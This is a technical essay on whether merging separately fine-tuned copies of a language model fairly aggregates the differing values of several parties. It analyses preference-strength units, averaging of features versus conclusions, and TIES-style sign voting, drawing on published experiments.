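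Xie and colleagues propose tuning each copy on a blend of the rewards, such as 60% one party's and 40% the other's, before merging. In their example, this brings the merged model to about (2, −0.58). They also prove that, for two rewards of unequal but uniform steepness, this method beats the plain merge over at least 71% of the range of preference weights. But parties who disagree must each give their reward to the other and train partly on values they reject, so they are no longer tuning separately.

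These results seem to conflict with the three-step argument, in which the right mixing weights are just the weights on the rewards. The KL penalty explains the difference, although this is a derivation and not a published result. If β is large enough to keep every copy near the base model, each expected reward is nearly linear over that short distance, and the penalty supplies nearly all the curvature. The parties share the base model and β, so they share that curvature, which makes M close to 1 and plain averaging nearly optimal. A party that cares more moves further from the base model. Without the penalty, each party keeps tuning until it reaches its ideal, and its task vector then records where that ideal lies but not how much the party minds missing it. Merging can therefore add up strengths of preference only if training has left them in the task vectors.

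### What the experiments found

Rame and colleagues tested their hypotheses on text, images and a simulated walking robot. They compared merging with *joint training*, which here means retraining on each weighted sum of rewards. They scored each method by the area between its range of compromises and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. Joint training did better on news summaries, scoring 0.340 against 0.367 for merging. Merging did slightly better on summaries of Reddit posts, scoring 1.176 against 1.186 for joint training, and the two methods tied at 0.140 on image captions. In the caption test, using the intended reward weights as mixing weights was close to optimal, which suggests that differences in steepness mattered little there. Doubling the length of training did not visibly harm the merges.

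Merging did less well when the rewards conflicted. When Rame and colleagues tuned an image generator on two measures of beauty, merging beat joint training. They then added a reward for images that an automatic filter considered safe. The filter flagged poor images less often, so this reward conflicted with the other two, and joint training scored higher. Joint training also beat merging on captions when one of the two metrics was an outlier. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that merging is likely to do worse when rewards are fully opposed, because the copies end up further apart and the guarantees weaken. Disagreement between parties about values is closer to this case than to that of two similar measures of beauty.

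Applying the first hypothesis to yes-or-no disputes also raises a problem. An engineer could share influence between the parties by lottery, picking one party's copy at random for each request with probabilities equal to the mixing weights. Each party's expected score would then be exactly the weighted average in the first hypothesis, so the hypothesis holds exactly when every party likes the merged model at least as much as the lottery. That is possible when both parties find some response acceptable. Suppose party 1's rewards, in units of β, are 3 for response A, 2 for C and 0 for B, while party 2's are 3 for B, 2 for C and 0 for A, and the base model is equally likely to give any of the three.

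| Response | Party 1's copy | Party 2's copy | Lottery | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 4% | 37% | 27% |
| B | 4% | 71% | 37% | 27% |
| C | 26% | 26% | 26% | 45% |

The logarithmic pool makes the compromise C the most likely response, although it is neither party's favourite. Each party's expected reward rises from 1.63 under the lottery to 1.73. This advantage disappears if C is removed. With only two responses and opposed parties, making A more likely than in the lottery helps party 1 and harms party 2, so the merged model can satisfy the hypothesis for both only by matching the lottery exactly. The earlier example with log-odds of +2 and −1 does not satisfy it, because the probability of A is 0.57 under the linear pool and 0.62 under the logarithmic pool, and party 2 would prefer the lower one. Summaries and captions allow many compromises, so good results on them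 are weak evidence that merging can satisfy both sides when they disagree about whether to give a particular output at all.

### Whether averaged parameters act like averaged outputs

The first of the three steps is the most doubtful. Rame and colleagues prove a version of it: the gap between averaging two models' parameters and averaging their predictions shrinks with the square of the distance between the models. But the proof works for any smooth output, including both logits and probabilities. When the copies are very close together, averaging either one gives nearly the same result. If the parties in the first example had log-odds of +0.2 and −0.1 instead of +2 and −1, both pools would give A a probability of 51.2%. The approximation is therefore most reliable when the logarithmic and linear pools are nearly identical, and it may fail when the copies are far enough apart for the pools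 to differ clearly. Claiming that merging yields a logarithmic pool in particular requires evidence that logits stay close to linear over the distances that real tuning covers.

Such evidence is scarce. In their caption test, Rame and colleagues also averaged the predictions of both copies, which worked better than averaging the parameters but took twice as much compute to run. The two methods are evidently similar but not interchangeable.

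Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) ran a sharper test in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*. They tuned copies of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image-recognition tasks and added up the task vectors. They also applied the same task vectors to a linearised model, which replaces the network with its straight-line approximation at the base model. If tuning stayed within the range where that approximation is accurate, the two models should have performed about equally well.

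| Average accuracy on the eight tasks | Smaller model (ViT-B/32) | Largest model (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Task vectors added to the linearised model | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| Task vectors added to the real network | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Copies tuned and merged as linearised models | 76.5% | 88.5% |

The linearised version reproduced only 38% of the smaller model's improvement and 52% of the largest model's. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that adding task vectors works instead because each vector changes the network's behaviour only on its own task's inputs, a property they call *weight disentanglement*. For example, a task vector for reading house numbers can leave car recognition unchanged. Their definition assumes that the tasks have no inputs in common. Weight disentanglement can therefore explain why merging combines skills, but it can't explain what happens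 when parties disagree about values, because they want different answers to the same requests.

The experiment doesn't settle the matter for language models, because its copies learned whole recognition tasks, and preference tuning with a strong KL penalty may move a model less. For the bottom row of the table, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tuned linearised models, which made the outputs linear in the parameters by construction, and the merged models beat the ordinary ones. Parties who wanted their merge to be an exact logarithmic pool could agree to tune linearised copies of a language model. The first step would then hold by design, and the second would follow.

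### Testing the sum of rewards without merging parameters

PoEM, a method Hamidieh and colleagues published in September 2026, skips the doubtful step. It leaves each copy's parameters unchanged, runs all the copies side by side and adds their log probabilities as it generates text. It is meant to predict what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce, without doing the training. If the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, PoEM directly tests the second and third steps.

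The predictions were good when the copies came from reinforcement learning on their own outputs. In one experiment, Hamidieh and colleagues tuned one copy for correct answers to mathematics problems and another for short answers, then trained models on three mixtures of the two rewards. PoEM came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained models' accuracy and within 15 tokens (text fragments) of their average length, while the better single copy was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. In a larger experiment with 32 mixtures of simple text features, such as formality and readability, PoEM's policy was always closer than the base model to the jointly trained one. The median remaining KL divergence was 24% of the base model's.

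Two other results are less encouraging for parties with conflicting values. Hamidieh and colleagues repeated the 32 mixtures with copies tuned by direct preference optimization on a fixed set of responses. PoEM again recovered most of the reward, but it was closer than the base model to the jointly trained policy on only 13 mixtures. Two models can thus earn nearly the same total reward and still behave differently, and parties presumably care about the behaviour. In the experiment most like the evaluators' dispute, one copy learned to be helpful and the other to be harmless, and about half of the training requests were harmful. On three mixtures of these rewards, PoEM's median distance from the jointly trained policy was 58% of the base model's. On eight mixtures of reward models that largely agreed, it was 29%. Three mixtures are too few to prove much, but the difference fits Rame and colleagues'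 finding that combining models gets harder as rewards diverge.

The identity in the third step applies to whole responses, but a language model generates a response one fragment at a time. Suppose two parties' copies are both equally likely to open with "Sure" or "Sorry". After "Sorry", they agree on what comes next. After "Sure", one copy gives version X 90% of the time and the other gives version Y 90% of the time. A pool taken fragment by fragment opens with "Sure" half the time. A pool over whole responses does so only 37.5% of the time, because every response that begins with "Sure" is unlikely under at least one copy. Pooling whole responses therefore makes openings that lead to disagreement less likely, while pooling fragments ignores what comes later. A merged model also generates fragments, so at best it approximates the fragment-by-fragment pool.

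This may matter little in practice. Hamidieh and colleagues estimated what the whole-response pool would have produced in six settings and found that its reward differed from the fragment-by-fragment pool's by at most 0.03 standard deviations. It was never closer to the jointly trained model, and was usually further away. But their rewards measured simple features of style, and the two pools are most likely to diverge in disputes about whether to comply at all.

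Hamidieh and colleagues also show why one can't judge how far the parties agree by comparing their parameters. The parameter changes of their 20 copies were nearly at right angles, but the resulting changes in behaviour overlapped a great deal, varying along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards. Two task vectors that look unrelated may therefore push the same outputs up or down, and adding them can reinforce or cancel a preference in ways one can't predict from the angle between them.

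### Merging compared with joint training

Another argument for the view starts from the training process. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, note that merging and joint training are two extremes of one algorithm. The algorithm tunes each party's copy separately for m steps, averages the copies, restarts every party from the average and repeats. If m is 1, every party takes one step from the same starting point, and the average of those steps equals one step on the weighted sum of the rewards, which is joint training. If m is the full length of training, the parties merge only once, at the end.

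For a single step of ordinary gradient training, then, averaging parameters adds up preferences exactly, with no assumption about linear logits or ideal policies. The equality fails from the second step onward because each party then computes its gradient at its own copy's parameters instead of the shared ones. How far the final merge departs from a sum of preferences depends on how far the copies drift apart.

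Ghari and colleagues compared the two extremes with an intermediate setting on three tasks, each with three equally weighted rewards. The table shows average scores, where higher is better.

| Task | Joint training | Merging once at the end | Merging repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing small molecules | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| Designing DNA sequences | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

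Merging once did at least as well as joint training on all three tasks and scored slightly more evenly across the three rewards. Merging repeatedly gave the highest averages, although its scores for molecules were the least even of the three methods. The figures for molecules and DNA cover only outputs that no other output from the same model beats on every reward. For the summaries, Ghari and colleagues tried seven sets of mixing weights and kept the best, an advantage that joint training didn't have.

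These comparisons support a limited version of the view. Merging comes close to what joint training on a weighted sum would achieve, and sometimes exceeds it, if the rewards partly agree and the copies stay fairly close. But almost all of this evidence is average scores, and a merged model can match the total without being the model that the sum of rewards would have produced, as happened with the copies tuned by direct preference optimization. Merging also can't be exactly equivalent to joint training when it does better on the stated rewards.

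### What sets the strength of a preference

Even if merging adds up preferences, it has to add them in some unit. The mixing weight and the task vector appear in the merging formula only as a product, λᵢτᵢ, so doubling the length of a party's task vector has the same effect as doubling its mixing weight. "Equal mixing weights" therefore means little until the lengths of the task vectors are fixed.

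Ordinary training choices affect the size of a party's log-odds, which in the third step are its difference in reward divided by the penalty β. When the two parties have log-odds of +2 and −1, the merged model gives output A 62% of the time. If party 2 tunes its copy again with half the penalty, its log-odds become −2, and the merged model gives A 50% of the time. With a quarter of the penalty, they become −4, and the merged model gives A 27% of the time. Party 2's values are the same in all three cases. The learning rate and the number of training steps can have similar effects. A party's log-odds may be larger because it cares more, because it trained for longer, or because it lengthened its task vector on purpose, and the formula treats these cases alike.

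Preference data doesn't supply a natural unit for adding up preferences. In the standard reward model, the difference in reward between two responses depends on how often people pick one over the other. It therefore measures how consistently a party chooses one response over another, not how much the choice matters to that party. People may be almost unanimous about a trivial matter of formatting and divided about a grave moral question, and a sum of such rewards would give the formatting more weight.

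The training method can also discard the unit of the rewards. Hamidieh and colleagues explain that GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning, divides each reward by how much rewards vary among responses to the same request, and that direct preference optimization uses only which response was preferred. Both methods therefore produce updates of about the same size however strong the reward is. An older method, PPO, keeps the scale if the KL penalty is part of the reward. If one party used PPO and another used GRPO, their task vectors would be in different units, and no one could tell this from the parameters alone.

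The obvious reply is to normalise, for instance by dividing each task vector by its length before merging. Economists and computer scientists do something similar when they compare people's priorities. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the overall results of policies for allocating donor hearts, and inferred how much weight each person put on goals such as survival and fairness. Multiplying all of a person's weights by the same positive number doesn't change their choices, so we can't infer the scale from the choices alone. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore set it by convention, making the weights sum to one in some calculations and their squares sum to one in others.

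The two conventions are interchangeable for one person, but they can give different results for a group. Suppose one party cares only about survival and another cares equally about survival and fairness. If each party's weights must add up to one, they are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and the group's average puts three times as much weight on survival as on fairness. If the squares must add up to one, the second party's weights become (0.71, 0.71), and the ratio falls to about 2.4. The parties' preferences are the same under both conventions, so neither party's choices could show which ratio is right.

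Dividing task vectors by their length applies the second of these conventions to parameters. It assumes that every party cares equally strongly overall and that parameter distance measures how strongly. The first assumption is a value judgment, perhaps a reasonable one if the parties are supposed to be political equals. Dividing by length also favors parties with few concerns. If one party has a single concern and another has a hundred equally important and unrelated ones, the first party's full vector length goes to its concern, while only a tenth of that length goes to each of the second party's. The first party therefore outweighs the second by ten to one on its chosen issue.

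The second assumption is an empirical claim, and it is probably false, since equal distances in parameters can produce very unequal changes in behaviour. The location of the changes in the network may also matter. LiNeS, a method Ke Wang and colleagues published in 2024, shrinks the changes to a network's early layers more than those to its later layers before merging. This can improve the merged model, but it also reduces the influence of any party whose tuning mostly changed the early layers.

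A better method would scale each party's contribution until every copy's outputs differ from the base model's by the same amount, measured on a shared set of requests. Someone has to choose those requests, and a party whose concerns rarely come up in them is scaled up more than one whose concerns come up often. GRPO's rescaling goes further and equalises the parties on each request. This assumes that each party cares equally about every request, so a party can't concede a minor point to count for more on a major one.

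Normalising the parties against each other also does not settle how much they should count together against the base model. When task vectors have equal lengths but point in unrelated directions, their average is shorter than each separate vector, at about 58% of its length with three parties and 32% with ten. Hamidieh and colleagues found a similar effect in behaviour. Without a correction, their pooled policies fell short of the jointly trained ones once they mixed more than two rewards. They corrected for this by scaling the pool up, by as much as the square root of the number of copies when the copies were unrelated. Without such a correction, each additional party with unrelated values moves the merged model closer to the base model, whose developer may not be one of the parties.

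A party that is content with the base model has the opposite problem. Its task vector is close to zero, so dividing it by its length would turn random noise from training into a full-strength preference. Without normalisation, the party can resist changes to the base model only through its mixing weight, which dilutes the changes the other parties want.

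## The view that merging averages the judgments behind the conclusions

On the second view, merging keeps the parties' reasons, which would be lost if it only added up their preferences about outputs. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives, called *features*, into new ones for the next layer. Suppose that some features in the middle of the stack represent premises such as "this output is safe". If merging averages those features, the merged model has averaged premises, and its later layers derive a conclusion from them. This argument is theoretical, but researchers have tested several of its steps.

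### Averaging parameters and averaging features

When an engineer averages two tuned copies of one base model, the merged model's features at each layer are often close to the average of the copies' features, as Zhou, Chen and colleagues found in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024). Write h(θ) for the features at some layer of a model with parameters θ, and λ for the first copy's mixing weight. *Cross-task linearity* then means that, at every layer,

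h(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) ≈ λh(θ₁) + (1 − λ)h(θ₂)

Zhou and colleagues found that the merged model's features closely matched the average of the two copies' features in both direction and length. They also checked that the two copies' features differed from each other, since a match would prove little if they were nearly identical. They tested small image classifiers, two sizes of a larger image model on eight tasks, and T5-base, an early language model, on six text tasks such as summarising news and answering questions.

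Another of their experiments comes closer to the second view. They took an untuned image model and replaced its features at one layer with the average of two tuned copies' features. The model's later layers could then do both copies' tasks, whereas with features from only one copy they could do only that copy's task. Later layers can therefore work from averaged features, at least when the copies have learned different skills.

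Longer pretraining made the match closer, but the similarity of the two copies' tuning tasks made little difference. Zhou and colleagues' theoretical guarantee, like the earlier bounds on merging, weakens with the square of the distance between the copies. They claim only approximate linearity, and they consider this compatible with Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' finding that the exact straight-line approximation fails.

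Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B for six tasks, including code and safety, and merged them in all 15 possible pairs. The cosine similarity between the merged model's features and the average of the two copies' features was 0.93 to 0.98. Even at 0.93, the part of the merged features that points away from the average is 37% as long as the features themselves. A feature that tracks one disputed premise could therefore fail to average without changing the similarity much.

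In *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that copies of two Llama-2 models tuned for mathematics, coding and translation were clearly not linear as a whole. This need not contradict Zhu, because they measured only the changes that tuning had made, whereas the cosines compare complete features, including everything the copies inherit from the base model. Dai and colleagues also found that each layer alone, with its input held fixed, responds almost linearly to changes in its parameters. The departures from linearity must therefore arise mostly when one layer's changed output becomes the next layer's input.

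Zhu's measurements fit this picture. The two copies' separate changes left a remainder in the merged features that was 1.5% to 14% as long as the features themselves, and each late layer amplified what it received by about 8%. The corresponding remainder in the merged model's outputs was about twice as large for code and safety as for code and mathematics. Removing the remainder from the features did not rescue merges that had lost their skills, so the copies' own changes caused that damage, not their interaction. This result is reassuring about skills, but none of these studies merged copies that had learned opposite answers to the same requests.

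### A small network in which the two procedures part

A worked example shows why small departures from linearity could matter. Suppose each evaluator tunes two parameters, which set the features for "safe" and "helpful" on the disputed output to +1 or −1. A later layer, which is the same in every copy, then computes

score = f(safe) + f(helpful) − 1

and the model gives the output if the score is above zero. In one version of the network, f is the identity, f(x) = x. In the other, f(x) = tanh(10x), an S-shaped function whose value is almost exactly −1 or +1 unless x is close to zero.

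| | Safe | Helpful | Score if f(x) = x | Score if f(x) = tanh(10x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1's copy | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Evaluator 2's copy | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Evaluator 3's copy | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Average of the three scores | | | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Merged model | +0.33 | +0.33 | −0.33 | +0.99 |

The copies behave identically in both versions, yet the first merged model withholds the output and the second gives it. With the identity function, each premise contributes only +0.33, and the two together do not outweigh the −1. The steep function turns each weak premise into a firm yes before the network combines them, as in the premise-based procedure.

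The steep function matches a majority vote only if the parties hold their premises equally strongly. If evaluator 1 tuned "helpful" to −3 instead of −1, its copy would behave as before, but the average for "helpful" would fall to −0.33 and the merged model would withhold the output.

The merged model gives the output whenever f(1/3) is above 1/2, whereas a straight line yields 1/3. A gentle curve can be enough to change the answer. If f is tanh(kx), rescaled so that the three copies' scores stay the same, the answer changes when k passes about 1.44. But not every bend favours the premises. If f(x) = x³, the merged score is −0.93, and the model withholds the output more firmly than the average of the conclusions would suggest.

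Averaging premises is therefore the same as averaging conclusions wherever the later layers are linear over the range between the parties, but the two can differ where those layers curve. If a network were exactly linear between the parties at every layer, there would be no fact about which of the two merging had done. Zhou and colleagues claim cross-task linearity for every layer, including the last, so their claim supports the first view as much as the second. The second view requires that features average well up to the premises and that the layers between the premises and the conclusion curve. Dai and colleagues' results allow for this, since in the worked network, too, each stage is linear in its own parameters while the whole is not. But they don't show where in a model the curve lies, or which way it bends.

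### Whether features correspond to premises

The network in the worked example has a feature labelled "safe". Real models have thousands of unlabelled features in each layer, and perhaps none of them corresponds to anything the parties would recognise as a premise. The usual reply is that researchers can find *directions*, which are weighted combinations of features that track a concept. They can test a direction by *steering*, which means adding it to the features while the model runs and seeing how the behaviour changes.

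Harm is the best-studied case. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for whether an instruction is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. To distinguish them, they added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless instructions. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Harmfulness thus acts like a premise and refusal like a conclusion. The order of the two signals across layers also fits this description. In the multilingual model that *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines, the harm signal peaks in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies refusal keeps growing into the late layers, in a nearly unrelated direction.

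The steering evidence is weaker than it looks. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the test and changed a third of one Qwen model's replies. A similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B disappeared in a stricter test that compared the harm direction with random directions of equal strength.

Reblitz-Richardson also tested how much a model's moral content affects its refusals, by swapping parts of the internal state between matched requests that the model judged differently. In OLMo-3-7B, swapping only the moral features reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on the model's moral judgments, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. A similar test in Llama-3.1-8B gave 79% and 85%. The OLMo test used 42 pairs of requests, too few to be sure of the gap. If the gap is real, the effect of averaging moral premises depends heavily on the base model. The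 averaged premises could determine what a merge of Llama copies refuses, but in a merge of OLMo copies they would mostly change what the model says about right and wrong, and something else would determine what it refuses.

Evidence about values other than harm is weaker. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. In *Steering Geometry* (2026), Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues extracted directions for 20 such values from a Qwen model and compared the angles between them with the angles on the circle. The best method reached a rank correlation of 0.51, which fell to 0.33 in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Where the match was better, steering towards one value also strengthened compatible values and weakened opposing ones, as one would expect of a real premise. However, directions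 optimised for their effect on behaviour steered about as well and hardly matched the circle. Successful steering therefore doesn't prove that a direction encodes a value, since the direction may be a shortcut to the output.

This work also covers only half of the evaluators' rule: harm and moral values, but not whether a particular response would help the user. Even "safe" may not be a single premise, because Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction can vary between categories of risk. Parties who disagree about medical advice may therefore be changing different features from parties who disagree about weapons.

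### Whether tuning changes the premises

The second view holds only if the parties' disagreements also appear in the premise features, and some evidence suggests that they often won't. Reblitz-Richardson followed OLMo-3 through its training and found that its moral directions were nearly complete by the end of pretraining. The first stage of tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later preference tuning did not rotate them further. The refusal direction, by contrast, came largely from tuning, and its cosine similarity with its nearest precursor in the base model was only 0.155. Zhao and colleagues report that when someone retrains a model to accept harmful instructions, its internal judgment of harmfulness stays largely intact.

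Outside ethics, too, two copies of a model can share a feature that affects their behavior differently. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) compares a base model with a copy tuned for reasoning. Both contain much the same direction (cosine similarity 0.74), but steering along it makes only the tuned copy go back over its earlier steps.

Suppose evaluator 1's tuning changes only how its copy acts on the base model's judgment of helpfulness, and the other evaluators' tuning works the same way. All three copies then keep the base model's premises, and so does their average. The merged model's judgments about safety and helpfulness would come from the base model's developer, not from the parties. The parties' disagreement would affect only the later layers, where merging might simply average their conclusions, as the first view holds.

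This evidence isn't conclusive. A direction can stay fixed while tuning moves particular requests along it, so that a copy treats some of them as safer than before. The tuning method probably matters too. A party that trains its copy to explain why an output is unsafe seems more likely to change the premise than one that only trains it to refuse.

Tuning may also change both the premises and the way the model acts on them, and then merging mixes the two. Take a simple model whose score is w × s, where s is a premise and w is the weight that a later layer gives it. Merging two copies equally gives

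½(w₁ + w₂) × ½(s₁ + s₂) = ¼(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₁s₂ + w₂s₁)

The last two terms apply one party's rule to the other party's premise, which neither party did. They can cancel a conclusion that the parties share for opposite reasons. Parties can reduce this risk by starting from a base model that already has a mechanism for refusal and leaving its later layers untouched, so that w is the same in every copy and only the premises differ. The score is then w × ½(s₁ + s₂). But the parties would have to accept the base model's way of getting from premises to conclusions.

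The premises must also mean the same thing in every copy for averaging them to make sense. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) provides some evidence on this, though for mathematics rather than values. Steering vectors trained on one tuned copy gave the base model between 28% and 74% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. Related copies therefore seem to share much, but not all, of their internal representations.

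### Public reasons or the members' own verdicts

Even if a merge worked by averaging premises, parties could reasonably object to it, because philosophers disagree about whether groups should decide by their premises or their conclusions.

The main argument for combining judgments on the premises is that people affected by a decision are owed reasons for it. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued along these lines that a public body should stand by its collective judgments on the premises, so that others can hold it to them and contest its decisions. If a body only counts verdicts, others can hold it only to the verdict. Reasons also apply to new cases. If a group has judged that a kind of medical advice is safe, it should treat the next example as safe too, and people can complain if it doesn't. This argument is especially strong for a language model, which has to answer many requests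 that no party considered.

One objection is that few members of the group may hold the public reason. Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, notes that when a majority accepts each premise and the group then infers the conclusion, only a minority of the members make that inference themselves. Only the third evaluator does. Porello therefore distinguishes two meanings of "and". In one sense, a group accepts "safe and helpful" if some majority accepts "safe" and some majority, perhaps a different one, accepts "helpful". In the other, a single majority must accept both. The evaluators accept "safe and helpful" only in the first sense. A merged model could therefore truthfully tell its users "most of us consider this safe, and most of us consider it helpful", but not "most of us consider this both safe and helpful".

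The first argument for aggregating conclusions is that it respects the members' own verdicts. Each evaluator has already weighed the premises and reached a decision, and the parties have to live with what the model does, not with how it handles the premises. A premise-based procedure can treat its members badly, as in List and Pettit's example, where it commits employees to a sacrifice that every one of them opposes. Parties with different values may also be unable to agree on what "safe" means but still be able to say whether they would want the model to give a certain output.

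When the premises have correct answers, a group can instead ask which procedure makes fewer mistakes. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, assume that members judge independently and are each more likely than not to be right about each premise. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the conclusion are equally bad, deciding by premises is better whatever the group's size or competence. If one mistake is worse, either procedure can be better. For three members who are each right about each premise 70% of the time, their model implies these error rates:

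| | Deciding by premises | Deciding by conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds an output that is safe and helpful | 39% | 51% |
| Gives an output that fails one of the two standards | 17% | 11% |

If good and bad outputs come up equally often, deciding by conclusions is better when giving a bad output is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as withholding a good one. Many parties would put this ratio far higher for dangerous requests and perhaps below one for everyday ones, so they might want different procedures for different topics.

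A committee can choose its procedure before it votes, so its members know which questions will count as premises. The procedure a merged model resembles depends instead on how the base model's later layers curve and on which features each party's tuning happened to move, and nobody chose either to get a particular procedure. The argument from public reasons is also weaker for a merged model than for a court, because it requires the stated premises to be the ones that produced the decision. If refusals depend as little on moral judgments as they appear to in OLMo, a merged model could give sincere-sounding reasons that had little to do with what it did.

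## The view that merging is a vote on each parameter

Both views so far assume plain averaging, in which every party's change to a parameter counts in proportion to its size. Many engineers instead use rules that choose the direction of each parameter's change by something like a vote, then discard changes in the opposite direction. On the third view, this vote is how the parties reach a collective decision.

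### Trim, elect, average

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-MERGING*, proposed the best-known rule of this kind. They wanted to stop averaging from weakening useful changes. Tuning moves most parameters only slightly, and these small changes hardly affect performance. But if one copy needs a large change to a parameter and the other copies contain only noise there, the average shrinks the large change. Changes in opposite directions also cancel. TIES-Merging therefore works in three steps:

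1. *Trim.* Keep each party's largest changes, usually the top 20%, and set the rest to zero. Call party i's trimmed change to parameter j τ̂ᵢⱼ.
2. *Elect a sign.* Add up the trimmed changes to each parameter and take the sign of the total, γⱼ = sgn(Σᵢ τ̂ᵢⱼ).
3. *Average the winners.* Average only the changes that have the elected sign. If Aⱼ is the set of parties on the winning side, the merged change is τⱼ = (1/|Aⱼ|) Σ τ̂ᵢⱼ, summed over the parties in Aⱼ.

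The merged model is θ₀ + λτ, where a single number λ scales the whole merged change.

Suppose three parties change a parameter by +0.1, +0.1 and −0.5, and all three changes survive trimming. The total is −0.3, so the elected sign is negative. Only the third party's change has that sign, so the merged change is −0.5. Plain averaging would give −0.1. If each party had one equal vote, the positive sign would win two to one and the merged change would be +0.1.

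Song and Zheng describe the election as "majority voting", but their formula adds up the sizes of the changes. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) is closer when it likens the election to a weighted majority vote. Even that slightly overstates what the election does, because a total always has the same sign as the average, so plain averaging after trimming would pick the same side. TIES-Merging does change the size of the result, because it averages only the winning changes, undiluted by those that lost or were trimmed away.

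This helps parties with unrelated concerns, because a large change that only one party makes to a parameter survives at full size instead of shrinking to a third. But the result can jump. If two parties change a parameter by −0.5 and +0.4, the merged change is −0.5. If the second party's change grows to +0.6, the merged change becomes +0.6, while the plain average moves only from −0.05 to +0.05.

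Many parameters also get votes from very few parties. If three parties each keep 20% of their changes and their choices are unrelated, a single party decides 79% of the parameters that change at all. When only two parties vote and they disagree, the larger change wins, as *SimMerge* (2026) states explicitly in its version of the rule for two models.

### How much the vote helps

Yadav and colleagues tested TIES-Merging on language and image tasks, and it usually beat earlier methods. On seven language tasks with T5-large, for example, it scored 76.9%, against 73.3% for adding task vectors. When they removed one step at a time, skipping the election lowered the score by 1.4 points in one setting and 1.1 in another. Including the trimmed zeros in the average lowered it more, by 1.9 and 3.2 points. Much of the method's advantage thus comes from not letting zeros dilute the changes, which has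 little to do with voting.

*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) separates the steps differently, in a merge of four specialist copies of one model. Trimming without an election kept 31% of the specialists' gains on average, an election without trimming kept 59%, and the two together kept 64%. The intervals around the last two figures overlap heavily. If the election in this test also included averaging only the winners, as it does in the full method, we can't separate the effect of the election from the effect of the averaging.

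Another experiment by Yadav and colleagues shows that signs matter a great deal and that the election often picks the wrong ones. They merged eleven task-specific copies and replaced the elected signs with those of a model trained jointly on all eleven tasks. The average score rose from 66.4% to 72.0%, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1%. If joint training is the standard for what the parties would have chosen together, the vote fails to recover much of that choice.

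None of these tasks required opposite answers to the same request. *Localize-and-Stitch* comes closer to a dispute about values because it tests a merge of two conflicting tasks. In that test, TIES-Merging did significantly worse than plain averaging, however many changes the trimming step kept. This is expected if the rule assigns each contested parameter to one side, since the merged model can end up with only part of each party's solution, and neither part may work alone.

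### The case for voting on values

Song and Zheng nonetheless recommend TIES-Merging for models aligned to conflicting values because, they say, it works by "preserving the dominant alignment signal in each parameter". They cite only Yadav and colleagues' paper for this, and that paper tested tasks, not values. "Dominant" means only that the changes to a parameter in one direction add up to more than those in the other, and Song and Zheng themselves warn that differences in training can cause this.

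A better argument for the view starts with Yadav and colleagues' interpretation of the sign of a change as the direction that reduces a copy's error on its own task. A party that raises a parameter can then be said to judge that raising it makes the model better by that party's standards. If every party makes such a judgment about every parameter, an election looks like a reasonable way to combine the judgments.

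Kim and Lee's MAPES, the pipeline that merges experts in instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness, comes close to measuring these judgments directly. They started with about 36,000 pairs of responses that raters had scored on all four values, and assigned each pair to the value on which the preferred response had the biggest lead. They then balanced the groups, which left about 22,000 pairs, and tuned one expert on each group.

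For each value, they also calculated a *preference direction* from 128 pairs. It records whether a small increase in each of the base model's parameters would make the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. The merge trims the experts' changes to the top 20% and elects signs as TIES-Merging does, using the preference directions only to break exact ties. It then averages the winning changes, giving a weight of up to 2 to an expert whose change agrees with its own preference direction and a weight of 1 to an expert whose change goes against it. If the winning changes are +0.2 and +0.4, with weights of 1 and 2, the merged change is +0.33 instead of +0.30.

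Kim and Lee compared merging rules on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, training each merged model further. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

| Merging rule | Score after further training |
|---|---|
| Adding task vectors | 46.4 |
| TIES-Merging | 47.3 |
| MAPES | 49.0 |
| MAPES with random preference directions | 44.7 |

Voting scored about one point higher than adding task vectors, and the preference weights added nearly two more points. Random directions did worse than no weighting, so the actual directions carry information about the values.

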